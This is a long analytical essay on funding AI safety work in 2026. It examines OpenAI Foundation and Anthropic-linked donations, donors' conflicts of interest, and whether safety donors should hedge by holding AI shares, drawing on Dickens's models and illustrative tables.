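Only the AI Resilience program clearly includes safety research. *Resilience in the age of AI* lists the program's four areas as model safety, biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Its author, Wojciech Zaremba, is an OpenAI co-founder who now runs the program. He writes that the early OpenAI team thought making AI benefit society depended mainly on technical alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, and that the OpenAI Foundation now sees alignment as one part of a larger problem. The foundation's model safety work covers independent testing, stronger industry standards and basic research on preventing or detecting failures, which is much the same work that safety donors already fund.

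The foundation hasn't said how it will divide the $130 million among the four areas. An equal split would give model safety about $33 million, or 3% of the $1 billion. SecureBio received a $17.2 million grant to detect new pathogens, on the condition that it spend none of the grant on its evaluations of AI models. If that grant came from the $130 million, at most about $113 million is left for model safety.

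Even if the entire unannounced third of the $1 billion were for safety research, the foundation's commitments to model safety would be about $450 million, less than 0.3% of its assets. The true figure is probably far lower. A broader definition of AI safety that includes defenses against AI-assisted attacks would add the biosecurity and cybersecurity grants, but the foundation would still have committed most of its announced money to other things.

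The OpenAI Foundation's share for safety might grow. It has set no timetable for the $25 billion it has promised for health and AI resilience, and a shortage of staff may be limiting its grants. In August 2026 it described its team as still small and was hiring for more than 20 roles, including someone to build the systems for making grants on such a scale. A new foundation with few staff can't sensibly give away $7 billion in its first year. But any increase that depends on hiring will come too late for safety researchers who need grants before then.

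### What one crash and one boom can show

The three 2022 episodes are closer to one observation, because cryptocurrencies and technology shares fell together as interest rates rose, and FTX's failure then added to the losses. Disappointment with AI caused none of this. In a slow world, investors would lower their valuations of AI companies permanently, whereas Meta's shares were back above their starting point within two years. A funder might spend from reserves during a temporary fall, but cut its giving deeply if it thought the loss was permanent.

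We can learn little about the fast world from the boom of 2025 and 2026 so far, because most of the Anthropic wealth is still subject to lock-ups. Much of that wealth also belongs to people with no record as large donors. Tallinn's habits help predict what he will do next, but they are of little use in predicting what an engineer who joined Anthropic in 2022 will do next spring, when they can give away $50 million for the first time.

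These gaps matter because a funder's giving habits can change the funding ratio as much as its investments do. Suppose the field's other funders have $10 billion and grant 5% of it each year, or $500 million. Their wealth then halves in the slow world or doubles in the fast one. The table shows their grants in the following year under four giving habits.

| Habit | Slow world | Fast world | Funding ratio |
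|---|---|---|---|
| Always grant 5% of current wealth | $250 million | $1 billion | 4 |
| Grant 5% of average wealth over three years | $417 million | $667 million | 1.6 |
| Grant 8% after a loss and 5% after a gain | $400 million | $1 billion | 2.5 |
| Cut after a loss but wait after a gain | $250 million | $500 million | 2 |

The funders own the same assets in every row, but with a need ratio of 2 and γ of 1, as in the earlier worked example, the field is over-hedged under the first and third habits, under-hedged under the second and fully hedged under the last.

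Tallinn's 2022 grants look most like the second habit, and so do Coefficient Giving's global health grants, at least for the first year. The OpenAI Foundation has so far waited after its gain. No funder in these episodes clearly raised the share of wealth they gave because the field was in trouble, though Tallinn came close by continuing to give while ether crashed. FTX fits no row because it went bankrupt and could no longer give.

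For the first year or two after a large change in wealth, established funders' funding ratio seems likely to be well below their wealth ratio. The gap closes over time if their wealth stays at the new level. A funder who averages over three years, for example, would reach the full ratio of 4 by the third year. A donor should therefore put more weight on the low ratios in the table if they expect the decisive period for AI safety to come in 2027, and more on what funders own if they expect it in 2035.

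## How much lab-linked money would fund the same work

The examples so far treat every safety grant alike, but other people's grants lower the value of a donor's next dollar only if that money is substitutable, meaning it would pay for the same work the donor wants to fund. Jeff Kaufman describes this happening to him in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*. He wishes he had given more to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, before Coefficient Giving began to fund it, and he doesn't want to make the same mistake by giving too little before Anthropic's employees start giving. He has less reason to hurry if they want to fund different things from him, which he says is possible.

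Money that comes from shares in AI labs could therefore be plentiful for one safety donor and almost absent for another.

### An estimate for Anthropic's shares

Before the listing, a writer on LessWrong guessed that about 7% of Anthropic's stock would end up paying for good AI safety work.

| Owners | Share of Anthropic | Part of their stake spent well on AI safety | Share of Anthropic spent well |
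|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 10% | 17% | 1.7% |
| Staff | 25% | 14% | 3.5% |
| Investors | 65% | 5% × 70% = 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Total | 100% | | 7.5% |

The writer guessed that AI safety philanthropists own 5% of the investors' shares and will spend 70% of the proceeds well. The writer then lowered the total slightly to 7%, called the inputs quick guesses and told readers not to defer to them. At the listing price, 7% of Anthropic is worth about $105 billion, more than fifty times what the main safety funders expect to give in 2026.

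The 3.5% staff figure looks too high. It assumes that employees had pledged 65% of their stock, or about 16% of the company, but Anthropic's filing and press estimates suggest that the pledges and the company's match come to only about 4.4%. Unless employees also give a lot outside the program, four fifths of those shares would have to go to good safety work to reach 3.5%. The original figures imply that about a fifth of pledged stock will be spent well on safety. Applying that fifth to the 4.4% cuts the staff contribution to 0.9% and the total to 4.9%.

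The investor figure is harder to check. It implies that safety philanthropists own about $49 billion of Anthropic stock, more than four times the $11 billion that Moskovitz and Tuna's former stake may be worth. Jaan Tallinn and others could own the rest, but none of them has published a figure. If the true amount is half of the $49 billion, investors contribute 1.1%. With both changes, the total is 3.8%, or $57 billion, which would still cover about thirty years of giving at the 2026 rate.

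Even if the total is right, much of the money may go to work that today's donors don't fund. The same writer thinks that funding AI safety nonprofits until AI far surpasses humans would cost only about $7 billion in today's money. They would tentatively spend most of the field's money on computing power, largely to run AI systems that do safety research. A donor who pays researchers' salaries today may never fund the same work as that money, but one who plans to buy computing power later would.

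Large funders also leave gaps because they have few people to assess grants. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled its staff in about a year and raised its grants from $40 million to more than $140 million, apparently without a fall in quality. It still had only three grant investigators in late 2025. A donor who looks for $25,000 pilot projects may face little competition from Anthropic's shareholders until someone hires people to find such projects for them.

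### What the owners say they will support

Amodei tied the founders' pledge to AI's economic effects, and Sataua quotes him warning of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". At least one of Amodei's personal gifts is closer to AI safety. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, reported that he gave to a political group that supports AI safeguards. A gift of that size is weak evidence of how the founders will direct their giving, because the average founder owns about $20 billion of stock.

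The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) reports that many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism. These ties make gifts to both AI safety and global health more likely. According to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Coefficient Giving is a favorite of Anthropic executives and is expected to be one of the two main channels for the new money, along with the OpenAI Foundation. Coefficient Giving is on track to give $2 billion in 2026, roughly half of it for AI safety. If new donors followed the same split, about half of what they gave through Coefficient Giving would go to other causes, such as malaria and farm animals.

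Anthropic's recent gifts as a company are even less focused on safety. Canelakes lists $50 million for San Francisco Bay Area nonprofits, $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, and $150 million for Claude Corps, which places early-career workers at nonprofits to help them use AI. These total $400 million, ten times what Anthropic has given to Public First Action, a group that advocates AI safeguards.

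The Public Benefit Fund will probably give little to independent safety research, since Anthropic keeps its own research, which also has commercial value, inside the company. But a donor gains little by paying a university for a study that Anthropic's staff would do anyway, such as one on how a model represents deception. Anthropic can also afford more of this research when its business does well, so a donor to similar work should include Anthropic's spending on it in the funding ratio.

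AI resilience is only one of the OpenAI Foundation's three initial priorities. In September 2026 the foundation announced work on AI forecasting for small farmers and added Paul Christiano to its board. Christiano has spent much of his career on alignment, so he may push for more spending on it. But we can't estimate how much more from one appointment, and the foundation has so far committed very little to model safety.

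### Whether critics of the labs will be short of money

Lab-linked donors can in good faith favor technical research over campaigns to slow AI. Most people who think nobody should be building advanced AI would not take a job at Anthropic. Its employees are more likely to think that researchers can solve alignment while companies keep building, so research is a natural thing for them to fund. A commenter on LessWrong expects most Anthropic money to pay for "inoffensive safety research" of the kind that AI companies already do.

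Transformer made a similar forecast in March 2026, predicting that money would go to groups that test models, study alignment or propose moderate regulation, and that little would go to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, has accused Coefficient Giving of not funding it because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. Coefficient Giving may simply think the campaign is a poor use of money, but for a donor who disagrees, the funding gap is the same whatever the reason.

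The matching program also gives employees a financial reason to favor charities over lobbying groups. According to one Anthropic employee, the program matches gifts of up to half of an employee's shares, but only if they go to 501(c)(3) charities. US law limits how much these charities can lobby and bars them from campaigning for candidates. Each share an early employee pledges to a charity becomes four, while gifts to lobbying groups aren't matched. Before taxes, a lobbying group would therefore have to do more than four times as much good per dollar to be the better choice. The employee now suspects that pledging the full half may have been a mistake for this reason.

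Bradley Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the new AI donors to look for measurable results. That may also lead them to prefer research, because a grantmaker can count the models a group has tested more easily than the laws a protest has changed.

Some lab-linked money could fund work toward slowing AI, since Anthropic has supported some of that work. In a June 2026 post quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the company said it would be good to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. It expected to do so if other leading developers verifiably did the same, and it promised to help build ways of checking. The San Mateo Daily Journal noted that Anthropic did not specify what it would do. Still, a donor who works at Anthropic could fund research on verifying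 a pause without opposing company policy. That money would substitute for another funder's grants to verification research, but not for grants to protests against Anthropic.

The gifts to Public First Action are firmer evidence than the statement, because they cost money. Public First Action can use them only for public education and policy, not to influence elections. In announcing the second $20 million, Anthropic (2026) argued that governments should be able to verify safety claims, fine companies and, when a model poses a serious risk of catastrophe, slow or block its deployment. These policies would bind Anthropic too. Anthropic also called for tighter controls on chip exports, which would hurt its Chinese competitors, so the gifts could serve its business as well as safety.

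Some critics think this isn't nearly enough. Nolan reports that on the day of the listing more than 100 people gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful AI systems on their own. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". An Anthropic spokesperson said the company wants AI companies to compete on safety. Donors who share those researchers' view should treat little of Anthropic's policy money as a substitute for their own.

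Lab employees don't always share their leaders' politics. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that OpenAI workers sided with Anthropic in their political donations. But the leaders have much more money. As a reader pointed out on Transformer, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife have pledged $50 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI regulation. That is more than Anthropic has given to Public First Action.

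Lab-linked money also funds opposition to AI regulation. If AI executives are richest when AI advances quickly, advocates of regulation will face the best-funded opposition at that time. Fast AI progress could therefore increase the need for advocacy money more than the need for research money, so advocacy donors and research donors may face different need ratios as well as different funding ratios.

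An EA Forum writer who worries about Anthropic's influence has proposed a test of the forecast. If the worry is justified, groups that recommend binding limits on AI should see below-average funding growth over the next five years. The test is sensible, but the result will come too late for anyone choosing investments now.

### Conflicts of interest

Employees who pledge shares to charity no longer stand to get rich from those shares, but they still have a reason to want the company to succeed. If the share price doubles, they can give twice as much, and a conscientious employee may care about that more than about buying a bigger house.

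The employee who described the match wrote on LessWrong that they sometimes argue inside Anthropic for things that would cost it money, and don't notice their shares affecting those arguments. They think friends, colleagues and living in the Bay Area bias people far more. They added that giving up their own shares would barely change the incentive, because colleagues with similar charitable goals own vastly more.

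Another commenter replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, and the employee agreed that this was a reasonable worry for an outsider. The employee's point about colleagues' shares is more convincing, but it also makes the problem bigger. If the main incentive is what other people's shares could fund, it affects everyone who hopes Anthropic money will support their cause, including people who own no stock.

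Charities that hope for these donations may hesitate to criticize Anthropic. Grantmakers may avoid recommending a campaign for a pause because it could annoy their other clients. This can happen without a threat or even a request. The public may also discount what these charities and grantmakers say. In Fortune (2026), DeVaan, a researcher who studies giving by the very rich, argued that the public, not AI companies, should decide the companies' altruistic duties.

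The conflict is sharpest for groups that test Anthropic's models. Transformer reports that Anthropic's safety policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and led the development of that policy, has acknowledged that the company's employees could become a major source of donations for these reviewers. A cash gift gives a reviewer no stake in Anthropic, but a reviewer that relies on these gifts could lose much of its funding by offending the donors.

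METR refuses money from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and it has turned down donations to stay impartial. Epoch AI accepts money from large labs. MIRI, FAR AI and the Center for AI Safety had no published policy on donations from lab employees when Transformer asked. Although METR does mainstream technical research, its policy excludes some of the new lab-linked wealth, so a donor to METR faces less competition than a donor to a similar group that accepts the money.

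A donor who doesn't depend on a lab's share price can also give a group some freedom to publish bad news. Suppose an evaluator has a budget of $10 million a year, of which $8 million comes from Anthropic shareholders who might stop giving after a damaging report. Another $2 million a year from an independent donor would raise its budget by 20%, but would double what it had left if the shareholders stopped giving, from $2 million to $4 million. The donation is worth more than its dollar value if it lets the group publish a finding it would otherwise have softened.

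This advantage is smaller if the shareholders would have stayed anyway, or if the independent donor also punishes unwelcome results. Passing money through a large foundation doesn't necessarily make it independent, since the foundation's budget may still depend on the value of Anthropic's shares. Small donors who buy AI stocks also have conflicts of interest. One EA Forum commenter admitted to feeling happier when their brokerage account rises 3% than when they hear that advanced AI is much further away than people thought.

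### Two donors with the same field portfolio

Suppose one donor funds mainstream technical research and another funds criticism of the labs. The other funders, and the assets they own, are the same for both donors. The lab-linked funders among them spend four times as much in the fast world as in the slow one, and they put most of their money into research and very little into criticism. All the amounts in this example are invented.

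| Other funders' yearly spending | Slow world | Fast world | Funding ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, from lab-linked funders | $400 million | $1.6 billion | 4 |
| Research, from independent funders | $200 million | $200 million | 1 |
| **All research** | **$600 million** | **$1.8 billion** | **3** |
| Criticism, from lab-linked funders | $5 million | $20 million | 4 |
| Criticism, from independent funders | $45 million | $55 million | 1.2 |
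| **All criticism** | **$50 million** | **$75 million** | **1.5** |

With a need ratio of 2 and γ at 1, research is over-hedged and criticism is under-hedged, so a donor who funds criticism to hold AI companies back has a stronger financial reason to own AI stock than a donor who funds research. The research donor does equally well with the AI share or the neutral asset from the earlier worked example, while the donor who funds criticism does 23% more good with the AI share.

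Owning the AI share is also riskier for that donor, because reporters and legislators may take a campaign less seriously if its main backer profits when the labs do well. If owning it made the donor's grants 19% less effective, the advantage would disappear. A research donor probably risks less, because other scientists can check a result regardless of who paid for it.

The donor who funds criticism would gain less from the AI share if other independent donors also moved to criticism when research had plenty of money. A writer on the EA Forum has already urged individuals to stop donating to safety research and support lobbying and advocacy instead. If $50 million of independent research money moved to criticism in the fast world, criticism would have $125 million instead of $75 million, and research would still have $1.75 billion. The funding ratio for criticism would rise from 1.5 to 2.5,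 and the advantage of the AI share would shrink from 23% to about 6%.

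## Numerical models of the best marginal investment

Without a model, it is hard to weigh other funders' holdings and giving habits against the need for safety work, and few people have published such a model. Michael Dickens built two in 2022, one for any cause and one for AI. In 2026, a writer on LessWrong modeled part of a narrower question, whether donors should sell their Anthropic shares.

### Dickens's general model

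Dickens started from a standard problem in finance, in which an investor who dislikes risk divides money among assets. Dickens added a mission target, which is a measure of the problem a funder works on, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. The value of an extra dollar is proportional to

mission target ÷ (funders' wealth)^γ

This matches the formula used earlier to define over-hedging if need is proportional to the mission target and funders' spending is proportional to their wealth. γ is the coefficient of relative risk aversion, and Dickens tried values from 1.1 to 2.

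The model has two assets. One is the mean-variance optimal portfolio, which has the highest average return for its risk and is what an investor with no mission would choose. The other is a pure hedge, which moves with the mission target but not with the optimal portfolio, and has an average return of zero. For climate change, the hedge might be shares in the oil company Exxon Mobil, combined with an equal bet against the S&P 500. If Exxon makes up 10% of the optimal portfolio, a funder who moves a tenth of their wealth into the hedge ends up with 19% in Exxon.

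The best amount to put into the hedge, as a fraction of wealth, is

(correlation × volatility of the mission target) ÷ (γ × volatility of the hedge)

where the correlation is between the hedge and the mission target, and volatility is the standard deviation of yearly changes. Suppose the correlation is 0.5, AI progress has a volatility of 20%, the hedge has a volatility of 18%, and γ is 1.5. The funder should then put 37% of their wealth into the hedge. They should also borrow enough to hold 165% of their wealth in the optimal portfolio, so the hedge is about 18% of all their investments.

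This formula doesn't include the expected speed of AI progress. Hedging only helps with surprises, so a funder who was certain that AI would advance quickly would have nothing to hedge.

For the inputs Dickens thought reasonable, the hedge made up between 1.7% and 29% of investments. Dickens settled on a long-run target of 5–20%, measured as a share of risk rather than money. If the hedge is twice as volatile as everything else, putting 11% of the money into it makes it 20% of the risk. Hedging raised the model's measure of expected value by only 0.01% to 0.3%.

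Dickens gives different advice for the next dollar. Many donors have a large legacy holding, such as stock in a company they founded, and Dickens asked what they should buy after selling a little of it. If they start with half their wealth in the legacy asset and half in the optimal portfolio, they should buy more of the optimal portfolio unless the model's inputs are extreme. A hedge may eventually belong in the portfolio, but a badly diversified funder gains more at first from improving their risk-adjusted return.

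The model treats all like-minded donors as one investor, so it describes what the whole field should own, not what one small donor should add. The result also depends on how much good money does at different levels of the mission target. If money did more good when the target was low, the same math would favor betting against the hedge. Dickens also assumed that returns are lognormal, which understates how often crashes happen.

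### The 2022 version for AI

Dickens applied the model to AI in *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, replacing the pure hedge with a basket of AI shares that a donor could buy.

| Asset | Average yearly return | Volatility | Correlation with AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy asset | 7% | 30% | 0.2 |
| Optimal portfolio, cautious version | 5% | 9% | 0 |
| Optimal portfolio, Dickens's preferred version | 9% | 13% | −0.1 |
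| Hedge (AI shares) | 7% | 25% | Varied, with 0.5 as a likely upper limit |

The cautious version holds the world's shares and bonds. Dickens preferred a "factor portfolio", which favors cheap shares and recent winners and includes a trend-following fund, but didn't expect to convince everyone that it would do better. Donors start with half their wealth in the legacy asset, half in the optimal portfolio and nothing in AI shares. The post lists γ as 1.5, although an appendix argues for 2 as a value more favorable to hedging.

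To compare the assets at equal risk, Dickens assumed that donors could borrow at 2% interest and aim for 30% volatility. The world portfolio would then return 12% a year and the factor portfolio 19%. By the same arithmetic, AI shares would return only about 8%, because they are already so volatile that donors could borrow little to buy more. AI shares would therefore return 4 to 11 percentage points less a year, and could make up the difference only by paying more when a dollar does more good.

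How much they catch up depends on how unpredictable AI progress is. Dickens estimated its volatility at 18% from the revenue growth of American industries, 15% from scores on AI benchmarks, and 4% from changes in Metaculus forecasts. The forecasts are the most relevant measure but had the least data.

| Volatility of AI progress | Correlation at which AI shares beat the world portfolio |
|---|---|
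| 20% | 0.25 or more |
| 15% | 0.3 or more |
| 10% | 0.5 or more |
| Below 10% | No plausible correlation |

In the first three rows, volatility multiplied by correlation is roughly 5%. Dickens's central estimates give less than 4%, because the average volatility was about 12% and a simple basket of AI shares had a correlation of at most 0.3. AI shares did worse than the factor portfolio even with optimistic inputs. Dickens estimated a 70% chance that AI safety donors shouldn't mission hedge with their next dollar.

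Modest changes in expected returns could reverse this result. With a volatility of 10% and a correlation of 0.2, AI shares became better than the world portfolio if they beat the stock market by 1 percentage point a year. To beat the factor portfolio, they needed an extra 3 points with favorable inputs and 10 with unfavorable ones.

Whether a donor can borrow matters just as much. Dickens thought that donors who can't borrow should probably hedge, because without borrowing, AI shares earn about as much as the alternatives. In the general model, being unable to borrow was a reason not to hedge, because the pure hedge earned nothing and displaced assets that earned a return. Many donors who could borrow would find the risk hard to bear. Dickens calculated that even a well-diversified portfolio with 30% volatility would have lost about 70% of its value in the 2008 recession and about 85% in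 the Great Depression.

### How the model treats need

Dickens called the formula for the value of money a weak point. In the AI version, the need for safety work rises in proportion to the speed of AI progress. The reasoning treats research as drawing ideas from an urn, any of which might solve the problem. If AI takes a long time to arrive, someone else will probably draw a given idea eventually, so finding it now makes less difference. If AI arrives in half the time, finding it now matters about twice as much. By this reasoning, the need ratio would be 4 if powerful AI arrived in three years in the fast world and twelve in the slow one.

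Dickens also considered the opposite conclusion, that an extra dollar would achieve less if progress is fast, because the problem might take a certain amount of research to solve and there might be too little time to do it. The urn seems to describe a field with many separate lines of work better, but it leaves out the start-up time that Forethought emphasized.

A simpler spreadsheet on the EA Forum shows how much depends on the need ratio. It assumes that money would be ten times as useful if AI arrived soon, and that AI shares would return 20% a year for ten years in that case. Owning AI shares is then as good as earning an extra 2% a year. Someone else's version lowers the shares' average growth to allow for their volatility, because large losses take even larger gains to recover from, and the benefit becomes a loss of 1.1% a year. But if money is a hundred times as useful instead of ten,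 the benefit rises to 24% a year. Nobody has evidence good enough to choose between ten and a hundred, and both are far above the need ratios of 1 or 2 used in most of the examples so far.

### When wealth compounds until AI arrives

Dickens also tried a version in which funders keep their money invested until transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Their chance of solving alignment depends on how much money they have by then. AI shares were the better marginal purchase only with absurd inputs, such as a volatility of 300%.

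The main reason is probably that a better return has decades to compound in a slow world, while AI shares have only a few years to outperform in a fast one. A donor who earns 12% a year instead of 8% has 20% more money after five years, but 122% more after 22 years, roughly the median forecast Dickens used. A dollar does more good in the fast world because funders have had less time to get rich, but not by enough to make up for the shorter time to compound.

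Even in this version, AI shares would make up 4–16% of investments if someone could reallocate the whole field's wealth at once. Dickens claimed that donors in 2022 had better investments to make first.

### What has changed since 2022

The assumption that donors start with no AI shares is now badly out of date. Dickens knew that some effective altruists already owned a lot of AI stock for other reasons, but assumed they owned none for simplicity. At that time, Facebook shares and cryptocurrency were typical legacy assets. So much of the money is now in Anthropic that the legacy asset and the hedge are largely the same.

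This weakens the case for buying more AI shares, which usually lost even when the field was assumed to own none. Dickens's inputs gave a long-run target of 5–24% of wealth in the hedge, though Dickens warned against treating that range as a practical limit. A field with 60% of its wealth in Anthropic would be well above that range. For the general formula to justify 60%, AI progress would need a volatility of 75%, assuming a correlation of 0.3, a hedge volatility of 25% and a γ of 1.5.

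That figure is less absurd now than it would have seemed in 2022. Dickens calculated the rate of progress implied by a forecast as 1 divided by the number of years left. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo changed his forecast for AI programmers, which raised this rate by about 70% in roughly two months. One forecaster in one unusual year is weak evidence, but if AI progress has become much less predictable, a larger hedge makes sense.

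Compounding also matters less now. If transformative AI is two years away, earning 12% a year instead of 8% leaves a donor with only about 7.5% more money. The version of the model least favorable to hedging relied on much longer waits.

The 2% interest rate was out of date within months. A donor who raised the world portfolio to 30% volatility through borrowing alone would have to borrow about $2.33 per dollar of their own, so each extra point of interest would lower the return by 2.3 points. AI shares need only 20 cents of borrowing per dollar to reach the same volatility. Higher interest rates also raise the yield on new bonds, which offsets some of the borrowing cost, but the world portfolio's 4-point lead was always somewhat uncertain.

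Higher volatility and higher borrowing costs favor investing in AI shares, but funders' large starting stake in AI companies is a reason to invest less in them. The effect of the starting stake is easier to be confident about, because filings show much of what Anthropic's shareholders have promised to charity.

### The 2026 case for selling Anthropic shares

In 2026, while Anthropic was still private, a writer on LessWrong argued that shareholders should sell most of the Anthropic stock they intend for longtermist giving. One reason was that other investments can earn more, mostly because investors can borrow to buy them. The other was that longtermist donors own too much Anthropic stock, so an extra dollar does less good when Anthropic beats other AI companies. The writer thought better returns were about five times as important as overexposure, though some collaborators disagreed.

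If funders were starting without their existing holdings, the writer would put only a small fraction of the money into Anthropic. The writer might still borrow to increase that stake, so the argument isn't that Anthropic is a bad investment.

The writer supported the argument with an estimate in Squiggle, a programming language for calculations with uncertain numbers. The model compares a dollar invested in Anthropic with a dollar in other AI investments that have the same expected return but don't move closely with Anthropic. It therefore tests only the overexposure argument. Better returns supposedly make up five sixths of the case for selling, but no published calculation supports them. The writer also warned that nobody had tried to find flaws in the model and that some of its inputs were unstable.

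When a reader asked which investments would earn more, the writer named two hedge funds that bet on AI, options on semiconductor shares, and AI shares bought with borrowed money. The writer admitted they had not yet been able to persuade anyone. Another reader worried that some of these investments would be worse for the world than Anthropic shares, because a hedge fund's money might speed up chip development.

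The writer also asked whether Anthropic's success changes the value of a dollar for reasons unrelated to donors' wealth. Donors might get better access to Anthropic's models and so find it easier to pay for AI systems that do safety research. But Anthropic might already have done some of the most useful safety work, which a less careful leading company would have left to charities. The writer couldn't tell which effect was larger and thought the difference too small to matter.

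### How much better other investments could be

Another LessWrong post, *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder*, estimates how much each investment will grow, as a share of the world's wealth, by the time superintelligence arrives. The guess that 7% of Anthropic will pay for good safety work also comes from this post.

| Investment | Growth in share of world wealth | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Average AI company | 15-fold | AI companies go from 4% of world wealth to 60%, after dilution |
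| Anthropic | 22- to 25-fold | Anthropic goes from 0.3% to 13%, with 50% dilution |
| Very aggressive AI investing | 400-fold | Better choices and borrowed money |

On these figures, Anthropic would return about 50% more than the average AI company. A donor who sold Anthropic shares to buy an ordinary AI fund would gain only if a dollar from the Anthropic shares did at least a third less good than a dollar from the fund. Overexposure to Anthropic might make that true, but returns alone favor keeping the shares. The claim that other investments earn more depends on the 400-fold figure.

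That figure is hard to believe for a large pool of money. A commenter objected that borrowing can wipe out an investor whose forecast is only slightly wrong, and that the best investments can't absorb hundreds of billions of dollars. The writer called the estimate "pretty unstable" and agreed that the post hadn't justified it. The writer also expects more than $100 billion to be available for AI safety. If Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May was 0.3% of world wealth, $100 billion that grew 400-fold would equal about an eighth of world wealth. A donor with $2 million doesn't face this limit, but could still lose everything.

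Risk is a better reason to sell. One commenter on the case for selling guessed that Anthropic shares were three to five times as risky as a broad stock market fund, and two to three times as risky as a fund of AI and semiconductor shares. An investor can borrow to buy more of a safer fund until the investment is as risky as Anthropic shares, so the commenter proposed dividing Anthropic's expected return by two to five before comparing it with the return on a fund.

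An investor comparing returns per unit of risk should count only the return above the interest rate on borrowing. Suppose Anthropic's expected return is 40% a year and the interest rate is 5%. An AI fund half as risky needs to return 22.5% to match it. The risk figures are guesses, since no company had ever grown so large so quickly, but one company is probably riskier than a fund of many. The comparison helps only donors who can borrow enough and survive a crash without having to sell.

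### A field with 60% of its wealth in Anthropic

A rough calculation illustrates how heavy dependence on Anthropic could affect the next donor. Suppose that 60% of the field's wealth is in Anthropic shares, which triple in value in the fast world and halve in the slow one. The other assets grow 1.5-fold in the fast world and stay level in the slow one. These payoffs are invented. Suppose also that the percentage change in grants is half the percentage change in wealth, so a 140% gain in wealth raises grants by 70%. The table sets starting wealth and grants to 100 each.

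| | Start | Fast world | Slow world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic shares | 60 | 180 | 30 |
| Other assets | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| **Total wealth** | **100** | **240** | **70** |
| **Grants** | **100** | **170** | **85** |

Funders have about 3.4 times as much wealth in the fast world as in the slow one, but give only twice as much. With γ at 1, the field is therefore under-hedged if the need ratio is above 2. If grants were proportional to wealth, the field would be under-hedged only if the need ratio were above 3.4.

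The next table varies γ and Anthropic's share of the field's wealth. The last three columns assume that grants change by half as much as wealth, and show the need ratio above which the field is still under-hedged.

| Wealth in Anthropic | Wealth ratio | Funding ratio | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.1 | 1.25 | 1.4 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
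| 60% | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 90% | 5.2 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.9 |

Uncertainty about γ matters at least as much as uncertainty about what funders own. For a field with 60% in Anthropic, raising γ from 0.5 to 1.5 doubles the threshold from 1.4 to 2.8. With γ at 1, raising Anthropic's share from 30% to 90% increases the threshold only from 1.6 to 2.5. How closely grants follow wealth also matters. If grants followed wealth fully and γ were 1.5, as in Dickens's AI model, a field with 60% in Anthropic would be over-hedged unless the need ratio were above 6.3.

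The field is under-hedged in every row of the table if the need ratio is 4, as in the urn example, and over-hedged in every row if the ratio is 1, even with no Anthropic shares. Better data on holdings would therefore do little to settle a disagreement between people who hold these two views. Forethought's reasons for thinking that funders could do more with extra time make a ratio of 1 a serious possibility.

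The donor's choice also depends on the odds of each world. If the fast world has a 25% chance, Anthropic shares and the other assets have the same average return of 12.5%. With 60% of the field in Anthropic and γ at 1, a small donor should then buy Anthropic shares only if the need ratio is above 2. If the fast world has a 50% chance, Anthropic's average return rises to 75%, against 25% for the other assets, and Anthropic is the better purchase at any need ratio above about 0.7. If the chance is 15%, Anthropic is the better purchase only if the need ratio is above 3.8.

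These figures take other funders' plans as given. That is reasonable for one small donor, but if many small donors do the same calculation and buy the same asset, they will change the funding ratio. The large funders may also respond, which would turn the problem into a game between funders and make it much harder to solve.

If Anthropic's shareholders sold half their stake and bought more of the field's other assets, the funding ratio would fall from 2 to 1.6. Following the LessWrong case for selling wouldn't necessarily lower the ratio, because that case includes making aggressive AI investments. Suppose the proceeds instead went into AI shares bought with borrowed money, and this investment grew fivefold in the fast world and lost 80% in the slow one. The ratio would rise to about 2.5, even though the field would depend less on Anthropic.

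The two-world calculation also leaves out a world in which AI advances quickly while Anthropic falls behind. If Anthropic shares halve in value and the other assets still grow 1.5-fold, the field's wealth falls to 90 and its grants to 95. With a need ratio of 2 and γ at 1, an extra dollar does 79% more good in this world than in either of the other two. Anthropic shares do badly there and cash returns no more than usual, so a small donor who wants money in that world should look first at other companies that would profit from fast AI progress.

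## What donors are advised to do, and the choices open to them

A donor who can't decide which shares to own can give the money away now. Jeff Kaufman usually gives half his income, and in December 2025 he considered also giving some of his savings, because Anthropic's staff might soon have billions to donate.

Kaufman gives the example of a charity that will get $1 million from other donors this year and $10 million next year. He has $200,000 to give it. If he splits the money evenly between the two years, the second $100,000 raises next year's budget by 1%. If he gives everything now, the same $100,000 raises this year's budget by 9%.

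The table extends the example to years when the new money doesn't come. It assumes that γ is 1, that the work is equally urgent in both years, and that money held back earns nothing.

| Other donors' gifts next year | Good done by giving all $200,000 now, compared with splitting it |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 73% more |
| $1 million | 4% less |
| $500,000 | 34% less |

Giving early does little harm if the Anthropic money never arrives and other funding stays level. It is a serious mistake only if existing funding collapses, because the donor then has nothing left to give when the charity is desperate for money. If the top and bottom rows were the only possibilities, Kaufman should give everything now as long as the tenfold increase was more than about 55% likely.

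### How much the new donors will give

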